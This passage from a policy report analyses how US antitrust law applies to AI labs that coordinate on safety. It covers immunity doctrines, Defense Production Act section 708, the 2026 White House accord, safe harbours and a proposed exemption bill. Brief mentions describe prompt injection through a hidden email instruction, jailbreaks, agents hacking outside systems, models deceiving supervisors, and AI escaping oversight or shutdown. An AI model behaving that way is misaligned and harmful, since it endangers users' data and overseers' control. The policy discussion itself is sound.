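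A state agency can also fail the test for immunity from antitrust law. North Carolina's dental board had eight members, six of whom were practising dentists. Dentists earned substantial fees from whitening teeth, and when beauticians began offering the service more cheaply, the board sent at least 47 letters telling them and others to stop. In *North Carolina State Board of Dental Examiners v. FTC* (2015), the Supreme Court held that a board run by people who compete in the market it regulates is immune only if someone else in the state government supervises it. The supervisor must actually review the substance of the board's decisions, not just have the power to do so, and must be able to veto or change them.

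California could in principle protect a pacing agreement in this way. It would have to pass a law allowing labs to agree on, for example, a minimum testing period, and have independent officials approve each agreement. A governor who merely praised the labs for slowing down would not protect them. Praise or requests from a president or other federal official would not protect them either, because the doctrine rests on respect for the states.

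### Federal regulation and legal compulsion

Federal regulation can displace antitrust law even if Congress never said so. In *Credit Suisse Securities v. Billing* (2007), 60 investors sued ten investment banks over the sale of newly listed technology shares. They alleged that the banks had jointly forced customers to buy more shares later at rising prices, or to pay inflated commissions on other trades, in return for a share of a popular offering. The Supreme Court ruled for the banks and considered four things:

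- whether the Securities and Exchange Commission had the authority to supervise this conduct;
- whether it used that authority;
- whether antitrust law and securities law might impose conflicting requirements; and
- whether the conduct lay at the centre of what securities law regulates.

The Court answered yes to all four questions. It assumed that securities law banned what the banks had allegedly done, but worried that antitrust juries would struggle to tell that conduct apart from the cooperation between banks that the Commission permits.

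Labs cannot rely on this doctrine yet, because no federal agency has authority over how fast they may develop AI. If Congress created such an agency, the statute might say that antitrust law still applies, as the Telecommunications Act of 1996 does.

A company is also safe when the law requires what it does. If a statute bars every lab from starting large training runs for six months, a lab that obeys has not agreed to anything. This defence only works if the lab has an actual legal duty. In 2005 American buyers of vitamin C sued its Chinese manufacturers for fixing export prices. The manufacturers said Chinese law had required them to coordinate, and China's commerce ministry supported them. The trial judge was unconvinced, and a jury verdict led to a judgment of about $147 million. The Supreme Court held in 2018 that American judges should respect a foreign government's account of its own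 law but need not treat it as conclusive. In 2021, 16 years after the suit began, an appeals court dismissed the case because it found that Chinese law had required the price fixing.

A voluntary commitment to the White House usually fails all three tests.

| Protection | What it takes | Why a voluntary commitment usually fails |
|---|---|---|
| State action | A clear state policy and active state supervision | The White House is not a state |
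| Implied immunity | A federal regulator that has legal authority over the conduct and uses it | No such regulator exists for the pace of AI development |
| Compulsion | A law or binding order | The companies are free to refuse |

### Section 708 of the Defense Production Act

In February 2026 Pete Hegseth threatened to use the Defense Production Act, a law from 1950, to force Anthropic to supply its models. The Act also gives competitors a lawful way to cooperate. Section 708 lets the government sponsor a "voluntary agreement" between companies and gives those who follow it a defence against antitrust claims. The process has five steps:

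1. The president finds that conditions "may pose a direct threat to the national defense or its preparedness programs". The president can delegate this task only to an official whom the Senate has confirmed. That official must consult the attorney general and the FTC at least ten days before approaching any companies, and must get the attorney general's permission.
2. The companies draft the agreement at meetings that a government official chairs. The government announces these meetings in advance, opens them to interested people unless secrets are at stake, and keeps a full transcript.
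3. The sponsoring official certifies in writing that the agreement is necessary and sends a copy to Congress.
4. The attorney general, after consulting the FTC, must find that no less anticompetitive arrangement could reasonably achieve the same purpose. This finding appears in the Federal Register, the government's official journal.
5. The companies carry out the agreement under active government supervision while the Justice Department and the FTC monitor its effect on competition. It expires after five years unless the government renews it.

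The defence applies in civil and criminal cases under both federal and state antitrust laws, including cases brought by subscribers and states. It also covers the meetings where the agreement is drafted. This breadth makes it much stronger than a promise by the Justice Department not to sue.

To use the defence, a company has to prove that it followed the rules and that its actions fell within the agreement. For example, if three labs had approval to delay models that failed a cybersecurity test, the defence would not cover a private understanding to delay other models. The defence also fails if the government did not actively supervise the agreement, or if the plaintiff shows that the company acted in order to violate antitrust law. It is a defence under American law, so it does not protect a lab in an EU investigation.

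The Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA) used section 708 during the Covid-19 pandemic, when hospitals were competing for masks, gloves and ventilators. FEMA held its first public meeting on 21 May 2020, and an agreement with manufacturers and distributors took effect on 17 August. It let them coordinate production and deliveries under FEMA's supervision and limited their access to one another's competitively sensitive information. The agreement was only a framework. The first detailed plan, for protective equipment, followed in December, nearly nine months into the national emergency.

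The Maritime Administration has long had similar agreements with shipping companies, which promise to carry military cargo in a crisis. In 2025 the Energy Department began using section 708 to bring nuclear fuel companies together. All these agreements aim to make more of something available. An agreement to develop AI more slowly would be an odd use of a law about production. However, the Act defines national defence to include protecting critical infrastructure, which AI agents have already attacked.

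### Carmakers, truck makers and California

In July 2019 Ford, Honda, BMW and Volkswagen announced a deal with California's air regulator to cut greenhouse gas emissions from their new cars by about 3.7% a year. The Trump administration was planning much weaker national standards. President Trump attacked the companies on Twitter in August, and the Justice Department opened an antitrust inquiry.

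It closed the inquiry in February 2020 without taking action. In June, John Elias, a career lawyer in the antitrust division, told Congress that the division's political leaders had ordered the investigation the day after the president's tweets. Makan Delrahim, who ran the division, denied that politics had played any part.

The carmakers had several possible defences, though no court ever ruled on them. They had been negotiating with a regulator, which petitioning immunity generally protects. When California completed the deal in August 2020, each company signed its own contract with the state, and none made promises to another carmaker. The state action defence was less certain, because California had used contracts instead of regulations and the companies had joined voluntarily.

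In July 2023, ten truck makers and their trade association went further and signed a single agreement, the Clean Truck Partnership, with the same regulator. The companies promised to follow California's emissions rules even if a court struck those rules down. In return, California softened some requirements and promised at least four years' notice of new ones.

The FTC investigated whether the agreement restricted competition. In August 2025 it closed the case after four of the manufacturers (Daimler, Volvo, Paccar and International) and the association disavowed the agreement and promised not to make similar deals with state regulators. That October, California sued the four companies for breaking the agreement.

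The FTC never had to prove its case in court, and a judge might have ruled against it. Still, the truck makers' legal position was weaker than the carmakers'. They had all signed the same document, which made it easier to call it an agreement between competitors. They had also promised to obey the rules even if the rules became invalid, so they could not claim that the law required everything they did.

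Both deals became antitrust problems because the federal government disagreed with California about pollution. A deal that AI labs make with one government could likewise become an antitrust problem under the next.

### The White House commitments of 2023

In July 2023 the Biden administration announced voluntary commitments from Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. Eight more companies joined that September, and Apple joined in 2024. Most of the commitments were about what each company would do by itself, such as letting outsiders test its models, protecting its model weights from theft and reporting publicly on its systems' limits.

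The companies promised, among other things, to share information about safety risks and to create or join a forum where they could develop and adopt shared standards. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI launched the Frontier Model Forum five days after the announcement.

The White House had asked for this cooperation, but its request gave the Forum's members no immunity. Their antitrust risk stayed fairly low because they mostly discussed testing methods and, later, exchanged warnings about threats. If they had used the Forum to agree on release dates, they would have been in much the same position as the oil companies whose committees Ickes had asked for.

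### The White House Accord on Super Intelligence

Trump and six technology executives signed a new accord on 29 September 2026, eleven days after the subscribers filed *Buist v. Anthropic*. The executives were Sundar Pichai of Google, Amodei, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Greg Brockman of OpenAI, Elon Musk of xAI and Jensen Huang of Nvidia, according to *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026). All four companies in the lawsuit had a representative among them.

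The Accord, also called the Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities, sets out four layers of control for each company. The company monitors its models for dangerous capabilities and misbehaviour, an internal team checks that this monitoring works, an outside auditor or evaluator checks it again, and an independent board committee oversees everyone involved. The six companies' one joint promise is to meet regularly to work out common safety standards, as Mascellino reports. The Accord leaves room for later legislation, but the companies' promises do not depend on it.

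Trump called the document "morally binding" and praised the companies' "tremendous self-policing", according to *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026). Amodei told reporters it was only "a start". TechSpot's *Trump unveils voluntary AI safety pact, backs more data centers* notes that the pact mentions no consequences for a company that breaks it, and that the companies can apparently choose their own evaluators and keep the findings private. In *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution* (Londono, 2026), the libertarian Cato Institute welcomed the pact as a step towards self-regulation.

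On 3 December the companies met members of Trump's AI task force and agreed on dates, which Stan (2026) lists in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*. The auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.

| Commitment | Deadline | Antitrust risk |
|---|---|---|
| Form an internal safety team | 31 December 2026 | Very low, since each company acts alone |
| Hire an external auditor | 31 December 2026 | Low, if each company makes its own choice |
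| Announce a timetable for technical safety controls | 31 December 2026 | Low, unless the companies plan their timetables together |
| Have minimum internal standards for those controls | 31 January 2027 | Low for a company's own standards; higher if rivals agree on when to hold back a model |
| Aim to hold a board committee meeting on compliance | 31 January 2027 | Very low |
| Meet regularly to establish standards and best practices | None | Depends on what the companies discuss and agree |

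The Accord almost certainly gives the companies no antitrust immunity. Mascellino mentions no exemption among the Accord's terms, and Trump could not have created one by signing it. No state is supervising the companies, no regulator has authority over how fast they develop AI, and nobody has ordered them to comply. The government appears to have published none of the findings that section 708 requires. The executive order Trump signed the same day does not provide immunity either, since it is about replacing the term "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence".

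Most of the Accord, however, does not need immunity. Six competitors signed the same document, so a plaintiff could probably prove an agreement, but an agreement that each company will hire an auditor restrains competition very little. It may even increase competition if customers can see which companies pass their audits. The regular meetings carry more risk. If the companies use them to decide that no model may go on sale without 90 days of testing, a court would treat that decision as an agreement between competitors, no matter who suggested the meetings.

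The Accord may still help the companies explain why they acted alike. If all six hire auditors in December, they can say that the White House asked each of them to, much as the guitar makers could point to pressure from the same retailer. That would be a good answer to a claim based on the auditors, but a poor one to a claim about slower releases, because the Accord does not ask anyone to slow down. The Accord also could not excuse anything the companies agreed to before 29 September.

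The presence of officials is little reassurance either. Andrew Ferguson, a vice chair of the task force, attended the December meeting, but he was also chairman of the FTC when it made the truck makers abandon a deal that another government had asked them to sign.

### Turning the Accord into a protected agreement

Labs that want to go beyond the Accord already have some options. Miller argues in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* that they have more room for collective safety work than the debate over a waiver suggests. For a slowdown, section 708 is probably the most protective option that needs no new law, but no administration appears to have started the process for AI safety.

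The task force could provide some of the groundwork. On 15 October it adopted its charter and asked the president's science advisers for a report on AI risks (Gold, 2026, *White House's AI task force gets to work*). The report is to cover cybersecurity and critical infrastructure, biosecurity, and the control of AI models. If the advisers conclude that agents like the ones that hacked outside systems in 2026 threaten the power grid, the president could reasonably find a direct threat to national defence.

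The attorney general's finding would be harder to obtain. Suppose the labs proposed that nobody release a model that fails a shared cybersecurity test until its developer fixes the problem. The attorney general would have to explain why sharing the test and letting each lab decide for itself was not enough. The labs could answer that competition would tempt each of them to release too early. *Professional Engineers* rules out that argument in court, but section 708 lets the government accept it if the danger to national defence is serious enough. A general limit on the pace of AI would be much harder to justify, because the attorney general could point to many narrower measures.

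The main obstacle is political, because Section 708 works only if the president wants the agreement, and Basu summarises the terms of the September pact as "Press ahead, project optimism and *police yourselves*". The process also takes time, as the task force has until mid-February 2027, 120 days from the adoption of its charter. If the government then moved as fast as FEMA did in 2020, an agreement could take effect in May. Before then, the labs could safely draft it together at the official meetings, but they would have no protection if they started the slowdown.

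## Safe harbours in existing US law

Rival labs can use Section 708 only if the president is willing, but they can use several other safe harbours without the president's support. A safe harbour is a rule that protects specified conduct from liability or limits the penalty for it. The other safe harbours are most useful for joint research and for warnings about cyberattacks, and none of them protects an agreement to slow AI development.

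### Joint research

In the early 1980s, American technology companies complained that they could not pool their research, as Japanese companies did, without risking triple damages. In 1984 Congress passed a law to protect joint research. In 1993 it extended the law to joint production and renamed it the National Cooperative Research and Production Act of 1993.

Any two or more companies can qualify, whatever their market share. They need a contract but do not have to form a new company. The contract can cover theoretical work, experiments, testing, the exchange of research information and some kinds of production.

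Courts must judge a qualifying venture under the rule of reason, both in federal cases and in cases under similar state laws. The companies do not have to file anything to get this protection. This protection also makes a criminal case unlikely, since the Justice Department generally prosecutes only per se violations.

To avoid triple damages, the companies must notify the Justice Department and the FTC within 90 days of signing a written agreement, naming the members and describing the venture's nature and objectives. The agencies then have 30 days to publish a short notice in the Federal Register. Protection starts when the notice appears or when the 30 days end, whichever comes first. Anyone who sues after that over conduct within the scope of the notification can recover only the actual loss, plus interest and legal costs. The companies must report any later change of membership within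 90 days of the change.

Suppose a joint testing programme unlawfully costs customers $10 million. They could normally recover $30 million, but if the developers had filed under the Act, customers would recover about $12 million, assuming 4% interest for five years. Filing is not a request for approval, and the agencies can still investigate the programme.

AI companies already use this law. MLCommons, an industry group that publishes tests of AI systems and has Google and Nvidia among its members, filed a notification under it in 2020.

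Most joint safety research fits the definition well. The definition includes the "testing of models", though in 1984 Congress was thinking of engineering prototypes. Felstead expects that labs could jointly design red-teaming methods (ways of attacking a model to find its weaknesses) and exchange technical benchmarks. Members may share information about costs, marketing or their own production only if the venture reasonably requires it. Two labs could probably compare how their unreleased models fail a test, but would have no reason to discuss what the models will cost.

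An agreement to restrict research probably cannot qualify for the Act's protection. Felstead relies on the Act's exclusion of agreements that limit output, but a more relevant exclusion covers limits on the members' *other* research, unless those limits are needed to prevent misuse of the venture's results or a member's confidential information. If three labs promised not to train larger models for a year, they would be limiting their other research for safety, which is not one of the permitted reasons.

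The exclusions also affect milder arrangements, such as an agreement between two labs to delay releasing models while they test them for each other. The Act would still protect the testing, but it excludes agreements that restrict how a member sells its own products, even if the research requires the restriction. The labs would therefore have to defend the delay under ordinary antitrust law, where they could argue that it is an ancillary restraint.

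Just Security argues that the Act will generally not help AI labs because formal contracts do not suit such fast-moving research. This is a problem for researchers who find a dangerous flaw and want to call a competitor the same day. But labs could sign one contract in advance and exchange findings under it for years. The members of the Frontier Model Forum have already signed an information-sharing agreement. A very vague contract would still be risky because the limit on damages covers only what the notification describes.

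### Standards bodies

Congress extended the National Cooperative Research and Production Act to standards bodies in 2004. To qualify, an organisation must develop voluntary standards by consensus, through an open process with a balance of interests, due process and a right of appeal. A qualifying organisation gets rule-of-reason treatment automatically, but to limit damages it must file its name, its address and documents describing the work within 90 days of starting work on a standard.

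The amendment protects the standards body but not the companies that take part. A company still faces triple damages if it participates directly in an unlawful standards activity and is in a business likely to benefit from it. In *Hydrolevel*, volunteers misused a professional society's letterhead. In a case like that, a society that had filed under the amendment could now limit its liability to the injured competitor's actual loss, but the volunteers' employers could not.

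A group made up only of leading labs probably would not qualify as a standards body. All the Frontier Model Forum's members develop AI, so the Forum would struggle to show a balance between developers, customers and the public. Standard-setting groups that do not meet the amendment's definition remain under the existing law, according to the statutory notes on PocketLaw. The labs could still write a set of tests together as a joint research venture, but a promise to withhold any model that failed the tests would fall outside the Act.

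### Warnings about cyberattacks

By 2014 some companies were reluctant to warn their competitors about hackers because their lawyers had told them that doing so might raise antitrust problems. In April that year the Justice Department and the FTC issued a joint statement saying that antitrust should not be a "roadblock to legitimate cybersecurity information sharing". Companies do not have to file anything to rely on the statement, but it does not bind private plaintiffs or the states.

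Congress went further with the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015. Under its antitrust exemption, found in the U.S. Code's *Authorizations for preventing, detecting, analyzing, and mitigating cybersecurity threats*, private companies do not break antitrust law when they exchange a "cyber threat indicator" or a defensive measure for cybersecurity purposes, or help one another to prevent, investigate or mitigate a threat. This is stronger than rule-of-reason treatment because a court does not have to weigh competitive harms against benefits. Companies do not have to file anything, but they must keep the information secure and remove personal details they know are unrelated to the threat.

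The Act does not permit price fixing, market division or boycotts. It also does not permit companies to exchange prices, costs, customer lists or "information regarding future competitive planning", as PolicyRisk's *Construction and Preemption* (2026) sets out. A lab could tell a competitor how hackers broke into its servers, but not when it plans to release a model.

How far the exemption extends to AI depends on definitions Congress wrote with ordinary hacking in mind. Under the U.S. Code's *Definitions* (2024), a threat indicator is information needed to describe or identify, among other things, a security vulnerability or a way of exploiting one. A vulnerability is any feature of hardware, software or a procedure that could help someone defeat a security control, which is a measure that protects the confidentiality, integrity and availability of an information system.

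Warnings about criminals who use AI to hack easily fit these definitions. A report on how OpenAI's agents broke into other companies' systems would also fit, because the definition of a threat doesn't require a human attacker. If a hidden instruction in an email can make an AI assistant leak its user's files, that flaw should count as a vulnerability.

Jailbreaks, which are prompts that make a model ignore its safety rules, are harder to classify. A prompt that makes a model explain how to grow a dangerous virus steals no private data and disrupts no computer. The labs could argue that it damages the integrity of the system, but a plaintiff could reply that the system is working normally and giving a harmful answer. A model's unexpected skill in biology, or its tendency to deceive its supervisors, fits the definition even less well.

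The Act may not cover distillation, in which a company trains its own model on a chatbot's answers, because it excludes conduct that "solely involves a violation of a consumer term of service". However, a White House memo quoted by the Competitive Enterprise Institute (2026), a free-market think tank, describes Chinese campaigns that used tens of thousands of proxy accounts and used jailbreaks to expose proprietary information. These campaigns look like more than a breach of consumer terms. Labs that shared evidence about the accounts would still have to avoid handing over customer lists or agreeing to refuse the same customers.

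Michael Daniel leads the Cyber Threat Alliance, whose member companies share threat information. He thinks there is a good argument that the existing definitions cover much of what AI requires, but he would add distillation explicitly, according to Roll Call's *Cyber information-sharing law stuck in Senate stalemate* (2026). Just Security holds that the Act does not cover the current AI risks. That seems right for biological weapons and loss of control, but too pessimistic for attacks on computers. The 2014 statement has a similar gap. The Competitive Enterprise Institute notes that it focuses on details such as network addresses and does not adequately cover information such as jailbreaks or poisoned training data.

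Project Glasswing is a good test of the exemption. In April 2026 Anthropic gave Amazon, Apple, Google, Microsoft and others access to a preview of Mythos, a model very good at finding security flaws, to use for defence. The legal scholar Madhavi Singh warned that the coalition might violate section 1. The exemption should cover members' reports of flaws to one another. It may also cover access to the model, as "assistance" in preventing attacks. But it would not cover an agreement among the members to keep the model from a competitor.

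The Act is in force as of early December 2026, but it will expire on 11 December unless Congress renews it. Its original ten-year term ended in September 2025, and it has since had several short renewals and lapses. DiMolfetta (2026) reported in *Stopgap funding bill temporarily extends key cyber info-sharing law* that a stopgap funding bill provided the current extension. Starks (2026) reported in *Business groups mount fresh campaign for long-term renewal of information sharing law* that the House version of the annual defence bill would extend the Act for ten years, but the Senate version would not. Senator Rand Paul, who chairs the committee responsible, wants Congress to restrict government pressure on social media companies first.

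If the Act lapses again, it will still protect information that companies shared while it was in force. For new exchanges, companies would have to rely on the 2014 statement, which has no expiry date. Daniel has not seen much change in how companies share information, but he thinks the uncertainty may have discouraged newcomers.

### Asking the agencies first

Before carrying out a plan, companies can also ask the Justice Department for a business review letter, which states whether the department intends to challenge the proposed conduct. The companies describe their plan in writing and supply the relevant documents. The department may ask for more information and contact customers or competitors. It can then reply that it has no present intention to sue, warn that it might sue, or decline to answer.

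The department reviews only future conduct, so OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind could not get a letter about the weeks of joint work they had already done by September 2026. It can also change its position. In 2015 it wrote a favourable letter about the patent policy of IEEE, an engineering standards body, but in 2020, under new leadership, it published a second letter warning people not to treat the first as an endorsement. However, the department's rules state that it has never criminally prosecuted a company over a plan after saying it did not intend to act, if the company had fully disclosed the facts.

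The FTC has a similar procedure. Its commissioners give advisory opinions on new or important questions, and its staff handle others. They will not answer hypothetical questions or consider conduct that is already under way. If the commissioners withdraw an opinion, they will not take action against a company that relied on it in good faith, as long as the company disclosed all the relevant facts and promptly stops the conduct. Staff advice is less reliable because the commissioners can overrule it.

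Neither kind of answer prevents subscribers or state attorneys general from suing. A judge might find the agency's reasoning persuasive, so a favourable letter would have helped the defendants in *Buist*, but it would not have ended the case.

Just Security objects that these procedures often take months, which is too slow for an urgent safety problem. The agencies can choose to work faster. In March 2020 they promised to answer questions about Covid-19 projects within seven days of receiving the necessary information. That July the Justice Department cleared a plan by Eli Lilly and five other drug companies to share information about their factories, but not their prices, so they could produce antibody treatments sooner. An even closer precedent for AI labs dates from October 2014, when the department cleared CyberPoint's plan for an online platform where companies could share reports of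 cyberattacks.

No frontier lab or AI safety body appears to have received a business review letter or an advisory opinion. An unpublished request could be pending, because the Justice Department normally publishes requests only when it answers them. Felstead suggests that the department could invite the labs to apply. The labs have some reason to hesitate, since they would have to describe their plans to a possible prosecutor and eventually to the public, and would find it hard to go ahead after an unfavourable answer. These drawbacks matter less for a long-term testing programme, which the labs would probably announce anyway.

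### The withdrawn guidelines

Until December 2024, companies could also consult the agencies' 2000 *Antitrust Guidelines for Collaborations Among Competitors*, which required no filing. The guidelines contained two safety zones in which the agencies would not challenge a collaboration except in extraordinary circumstances.

The general zone covered collaborations whose members together had no more than 20% of each affected market. The leading labs together would exceed that share of almost any market for frontier models. The research zone had no market-share limit. It applied if at least three other independently controlled research efforts had the specialised assets and the incentive to do closely comparable research.

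This report applies the research zone to today's labs by assuming that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceXAI are the only American companies doing comparable work. This overstates how comparable Meta's and SpaceXAI's work is, and it leaves out Amazon and Microsoft, which also build models.

| Labs that collaborate | Comparable American labs outside | Chinese labs needed to reach three |
|---|---|---|
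| OpenAI and Anthropic | Google, Meta, SpaceXAI | 0 |
| OpenAI, Anthropic and Google | Meta, SpaceXAI | 1 |
| The four companies in *Buist* | Meta | 2 |
| The members of the Frontier Model Forum | SpaceXAI | 2 |

Two labs would therefore have only just qualified, while larger groups would have qualified only if the agencies counted Chinese competitors. The Forum's director, Chris Meserole, testified that foreign labs match American capabilities within four to six months, which seems close enough to count. But a White House official has said that the Chinese company Moonshot AI distilled Anthropic's Fable model to develop Kimi K3. A Chinese lab that progresses partly by copying American models might slow down when the American labs do, so the agencies could have refused to count it as an independent effort.

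The count would also depend on the research. Universities and independent testers can do some safety research, but few have a lab's computing power or access to unreleased models.

The guidelines would not have protected a slowdown in any case, because neither zone covered agreements that were illegal per se. The agencies withdrew the guidelines partly because the text did not address new technologies such as AI. Andrew Ferguson, who now chairs the FTC, voted against the withdrawal, and another commissioner, Melissa Holyoak, complained that the agencies had offered no replacement. In February 2026, the agencies asked for comments on possible new guidance. The withdrawal did not change the law, so joint research that was lawful before is still lawful.

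### Five joint activities

The table below shows how these protections apply to five things labs might do together. Where a protection does not apply, the activity may still be lawful under ordinary antitrust rules.

| Activity | Research Act | 2004 standards amendment | 2015 cyber-sharing Act | Business review letter or FTC opinion | 2000 research zone (withdrawn) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red-team research | Yes, under a contract | No | Only for computer security | Good candidate | Yes, with three comparable rivals outside |
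| Threat sharing | Possibly, as part of joint research | No | Yes for cyberattacks; doubtful for jailbreaks and distillation | Too slow for one warning; suitable for a permanent scheme | Only as part of joint research |
| Common evaluation standard | Covers developing the tests, but not a promise to withhold models | Protects a qualifying body, but not the labs | No | Good candidate if adoption is voluntary | Only for the research behind it |
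| Joint incident database | Probably, if the labs use it for research under a contract | No | Yes for cyber incidents; mostly no for others | Good candidate, with a 2014 precedent | Only as part of joint research |
| Slowdown | Almost certainly excluded | No | No | A favourable answer is unlikely | No |

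## The case for and against an AI safety exemption

The existing safe harbours do not cover a slowdown, so in 2026 AI companies and a group of lawmakers sought an antitrust exemption, which is a statute that takes named conduct outside antitrust law. Supporters argue that antitrust law is keeping the labs from working together to make AI safer, but the evidence for this is mixed.

### Does antitrust law deter safety cooperation?

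The most specific evidence for an exemption is Chris Meserole's testimony that antitrust concerns kept the Frontier Model Forum's members from discussing how to stop distillation. *OpenAI Says AI Safety Coordination Could Collide With Antitrust Law* (Abdullahi, 2026) reports that OpenAI has asked Congress to clarify whether a coordinated slowdown could violate antitrust law. In September Amodei wrote that some useful forms of coordination "will require government support". All three speak for companies that an exemption would protect. A memo showing that lawyers had blocked a particular warning or test would therefore be better evidence, but no lab appears to have published one.

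Some people with less to gain from an exemption also think the law has this effect. One of the antitrust specialists the U.S. Chamber of Commerce consulted in November opposed an exemption, but accepted that fear of legal risk could discourage cooperation that helps competition. The Justice Department and the FTC issued their 2014 statement because of a similar worry about sharing cyberattack warnings.

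The labs' behaviour suggests legal doubt has a limited effect on their cooperation. They signed an information-sharing agreement through the Forum, two of them tested each other's models, and three worked together for weeks in 2026. If legal doubt were the main obstacle, at least one lab would probably have asked for a business review letter by now, but none appears to have received one.

Labs can also share a good deal without dealing with rivals. A lab that invents a better test for dangerous capabilities can publish it. But publishing an unfixed security flaw would be unsafe, so antitrust is a more believable reason for keeping quiet about flaws than about tests.

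Even some supporters of an exemption suspect that companies use antitrust as an excuse. Sunny Gandhi of the advocacy group Encode AI said that when companies can coordinate without legal risk, "they lose the excuse for staying silent" (press release from Senator Adam Schiff's office, 2026, *Sens. Schiff and Banks, Reps. Latta and Whitesides Introduce Bipartisan Bill*).

Commercial pressure may explain the lack of a slowdown better than antitrust law does. Any lab may lawfully slow down by itself, but Axios reported in July that none could afford to. An exemption would not remove that pressure. Still, the two obstacles reinforce each other, because a lab that finds it too expensive to slow down alone takes a legal risk if it coordinates with its rivals. A company may also have a valid legal reason to refuse an agreement that it did not want anyway.

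Antitrust law probably discourages some exchanges about security, though nobody has measured how many. It is also a serious obstacle to a binding pause among the leading labs, but nobody knows whether they would agree to one if it were legal.

### The requests of September 2026

OpenAI asked Congress for mandatory national safety rules, including independent assessments, incident reports and evaluations before a model's release, as Stanciuc (2026) reports in *OpenAI asks Congress for mandatory national AI safety rules before it adjourns*. Within a few days, by 14 September, it was also asking Congress to clarify antitrust law. This is a smaller request than an exemption, but it has its own risk, since Congress could respond that a coordinated slowdown is illegal.

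Amodei's "narrow waiver" was for certain safety conversations. A waiver limited to conversations would not protect agreements the companies reached in them. For example, four labs could discuss whether a new type of model was too dangerous to train, but if they promised one another not to train it, their subscribers could still sue over the promise.

The companies also seem to have asked for more than this. Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* reports that they approached Congress and federal regulators about a broad exemption that would let them coordinate a slowdown.

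Labs could argue that an exemption would give them more time for safety research. Amodei argues that a pause made little sense in 2023, when researchers could learn little about controlling dangerous models from the weak ones available. He now thinks an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk if labs spent it on that research. He also fears that within six to twelve months a swarm of misaligned agents could take over the entire internet. If he is right about the timing, an exemption would have to pass unusually quickly to help much.

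The five principles for AI legislation that Amodei proposed in November do not include an antitrust exemption. Labs would not need one to obey the legal speed limit he wants.

### The exemption in Congress

Lawmakers had begun work on an exemption months before Amodei's essay. Bob Latta, a Republican congressman from Ohio, proposed one in June in the House Rules Committee's *Amendment to Rules Committee Print 119–33* (2026). On 13 July Senators Adam Schiff, a California Democrat, and Jim Banks, an Indiana Republican, submitted a similar amendment to the annual defence bill. Its text is in the Congressional Record's *Senate Resolution 801* (2026). The Senate ordered the amendment to "lie on the table", which kept it available for a later vote.

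Senators secured a narrow exemption in the defence legislation earlier in the year, according to *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill* (Gold, 2026). As of early December, Congress does not appear to have enacted it.

On 23 July, Schiff and Banks introduced a separate bill, the U.S. Senate's *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act* (2026). Latta and George Whitesides, a California Democrat, introduced the House version. The bills went to the two chambers' judiciary committees, according to the bill tracker PolicySoup's *S. 5105* (2026) and *H.R. 9914* (2026). There is no sign that either has reached a vote.

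Schiff's office presented the bill mainly as a defence against Chinese companies that distil American models, but it would also make some slowdowns legal. It would protect two kinds of conduct:

- Companies could exchange information or assistance about a listed AI security risk.
- They could agree to delay or limit the development, training, testing, release or use of AI in order to reduce a listed risk, if they first described the risk and the proposed limit in a written notice to the head of the Justice Department's antitrust division.

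The listed risks include help with biological, chemical, nuclear or cyber weapons, serious disruption of critical infrastructure, and AI that people can no longer oversee or shut down. Self-improving AI counts if it creates a substantial risk of one of these dangers. The list also covers theft or hostile use by China, Russia, Iran or North Korea, and distillation that benefits one of those countries or creates one of the other risks. A jailbreak that makes a model explain how to grow a dangerous virus would fit this list much more easily than it fits the 2015 cyber-sharing Act. Job losses and harm to children are not on the list, so labs could not use the exemption to limit competition on those grounds.

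The wording on slowdowns broadened during the summer. The amendments of June and July protected companies that exchanged information or assistance in order to coordinate a delay. A plaintiff could have argued that this protected the discussion but not the delay itself. The bill of 23 July instead protects companies that "coordinate or enter into agreements", which plainly covers the delay too. By the time Amodei asked for a narrow waiver for conversations, Congress already had this broader bill.

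Labs might find the exemption hard to use. A company would have to prove that it acted in good faith and for the "exclusive purpose" of reducing a listed risk, with no more than an "insubstantial part" of its conduct serving any other purpose.

If several labs agreed not to start larger training runs for six months, they would all save a great deal of money on computing. Anthropic would do so while preparing to sell shares to the public, a plan that *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026) mentions. Subscribers could argue that higher profits were a substantial part of the agreement's purpose. The labs could reply that the savings were only a side benefit, but to prove it they might have to hand over their internal messages and wait for a trial.

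The U.S. Senate bill expressly rules out price fixing, market division and boycotts, but only in information exchanges. The drafters may have left slowdown agreements out of this clause because an agreement to withhold a model can itself look like a boycott. The exclusive-purpose test would therefore be the main safeguard against a slowdown agreement that also divided up customers.

The bill has an unusual mix of supporters, including the Future of Life Institute, which organised the 2023 appeal for a pause, and the America First Policy Institute, which is close to President Trump. Google is the only frontier lab on the list that Schiff's office published. It is also a defendant in *Buist v. Anthropic*, but the bill could not excuse past conduct because a company must notify the government before a slowdown starts. In its statement, Google praised sharing threat intelligence and working jointly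 on standards, but did not mention slowdowns.

### How officials replied

The FTC's chairman, Andrew Ferguson, doubted the sincerity of companies that sought both more safety regulation and an antitrust exemption, according to Law360's *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield*. The two requests are compatible, because an exemption could cover the years it takes to set up a regulator. But Ferguson has some reason for suspicion, because the leading labs might profit from both. Regulation can raise costs for new competitors, and an exemption can let established companies agree on how hard to compete.

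Law360 reports that the Trump administration also called the companies' bid "moat-digging", meaning an attempt to protect their position from competitors. A post defending Anthropic, archived by The Code, answers a similar charge about regulation. It points out that SB 53, a California AI law Anthropic supported, exempts companies below a $500 million threshold, and claims that Anthropic tries to design rules that slow the leading companies and help smaller ones.

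This is a fair answer on regulation, but an exemption raises a different problem. A slowdown by the leaders alone would help smaller competitors catch up. But a limit on the pace of development that applied to every lab could preserve the current ranking, and Karpf argues that Anthropic is winning the race. Joint action against distillation could hurt cheaper competitors. The "moat" criticism is therefore stronger against shared limits and restrictions on access than against a pause that binds only the leading labs.

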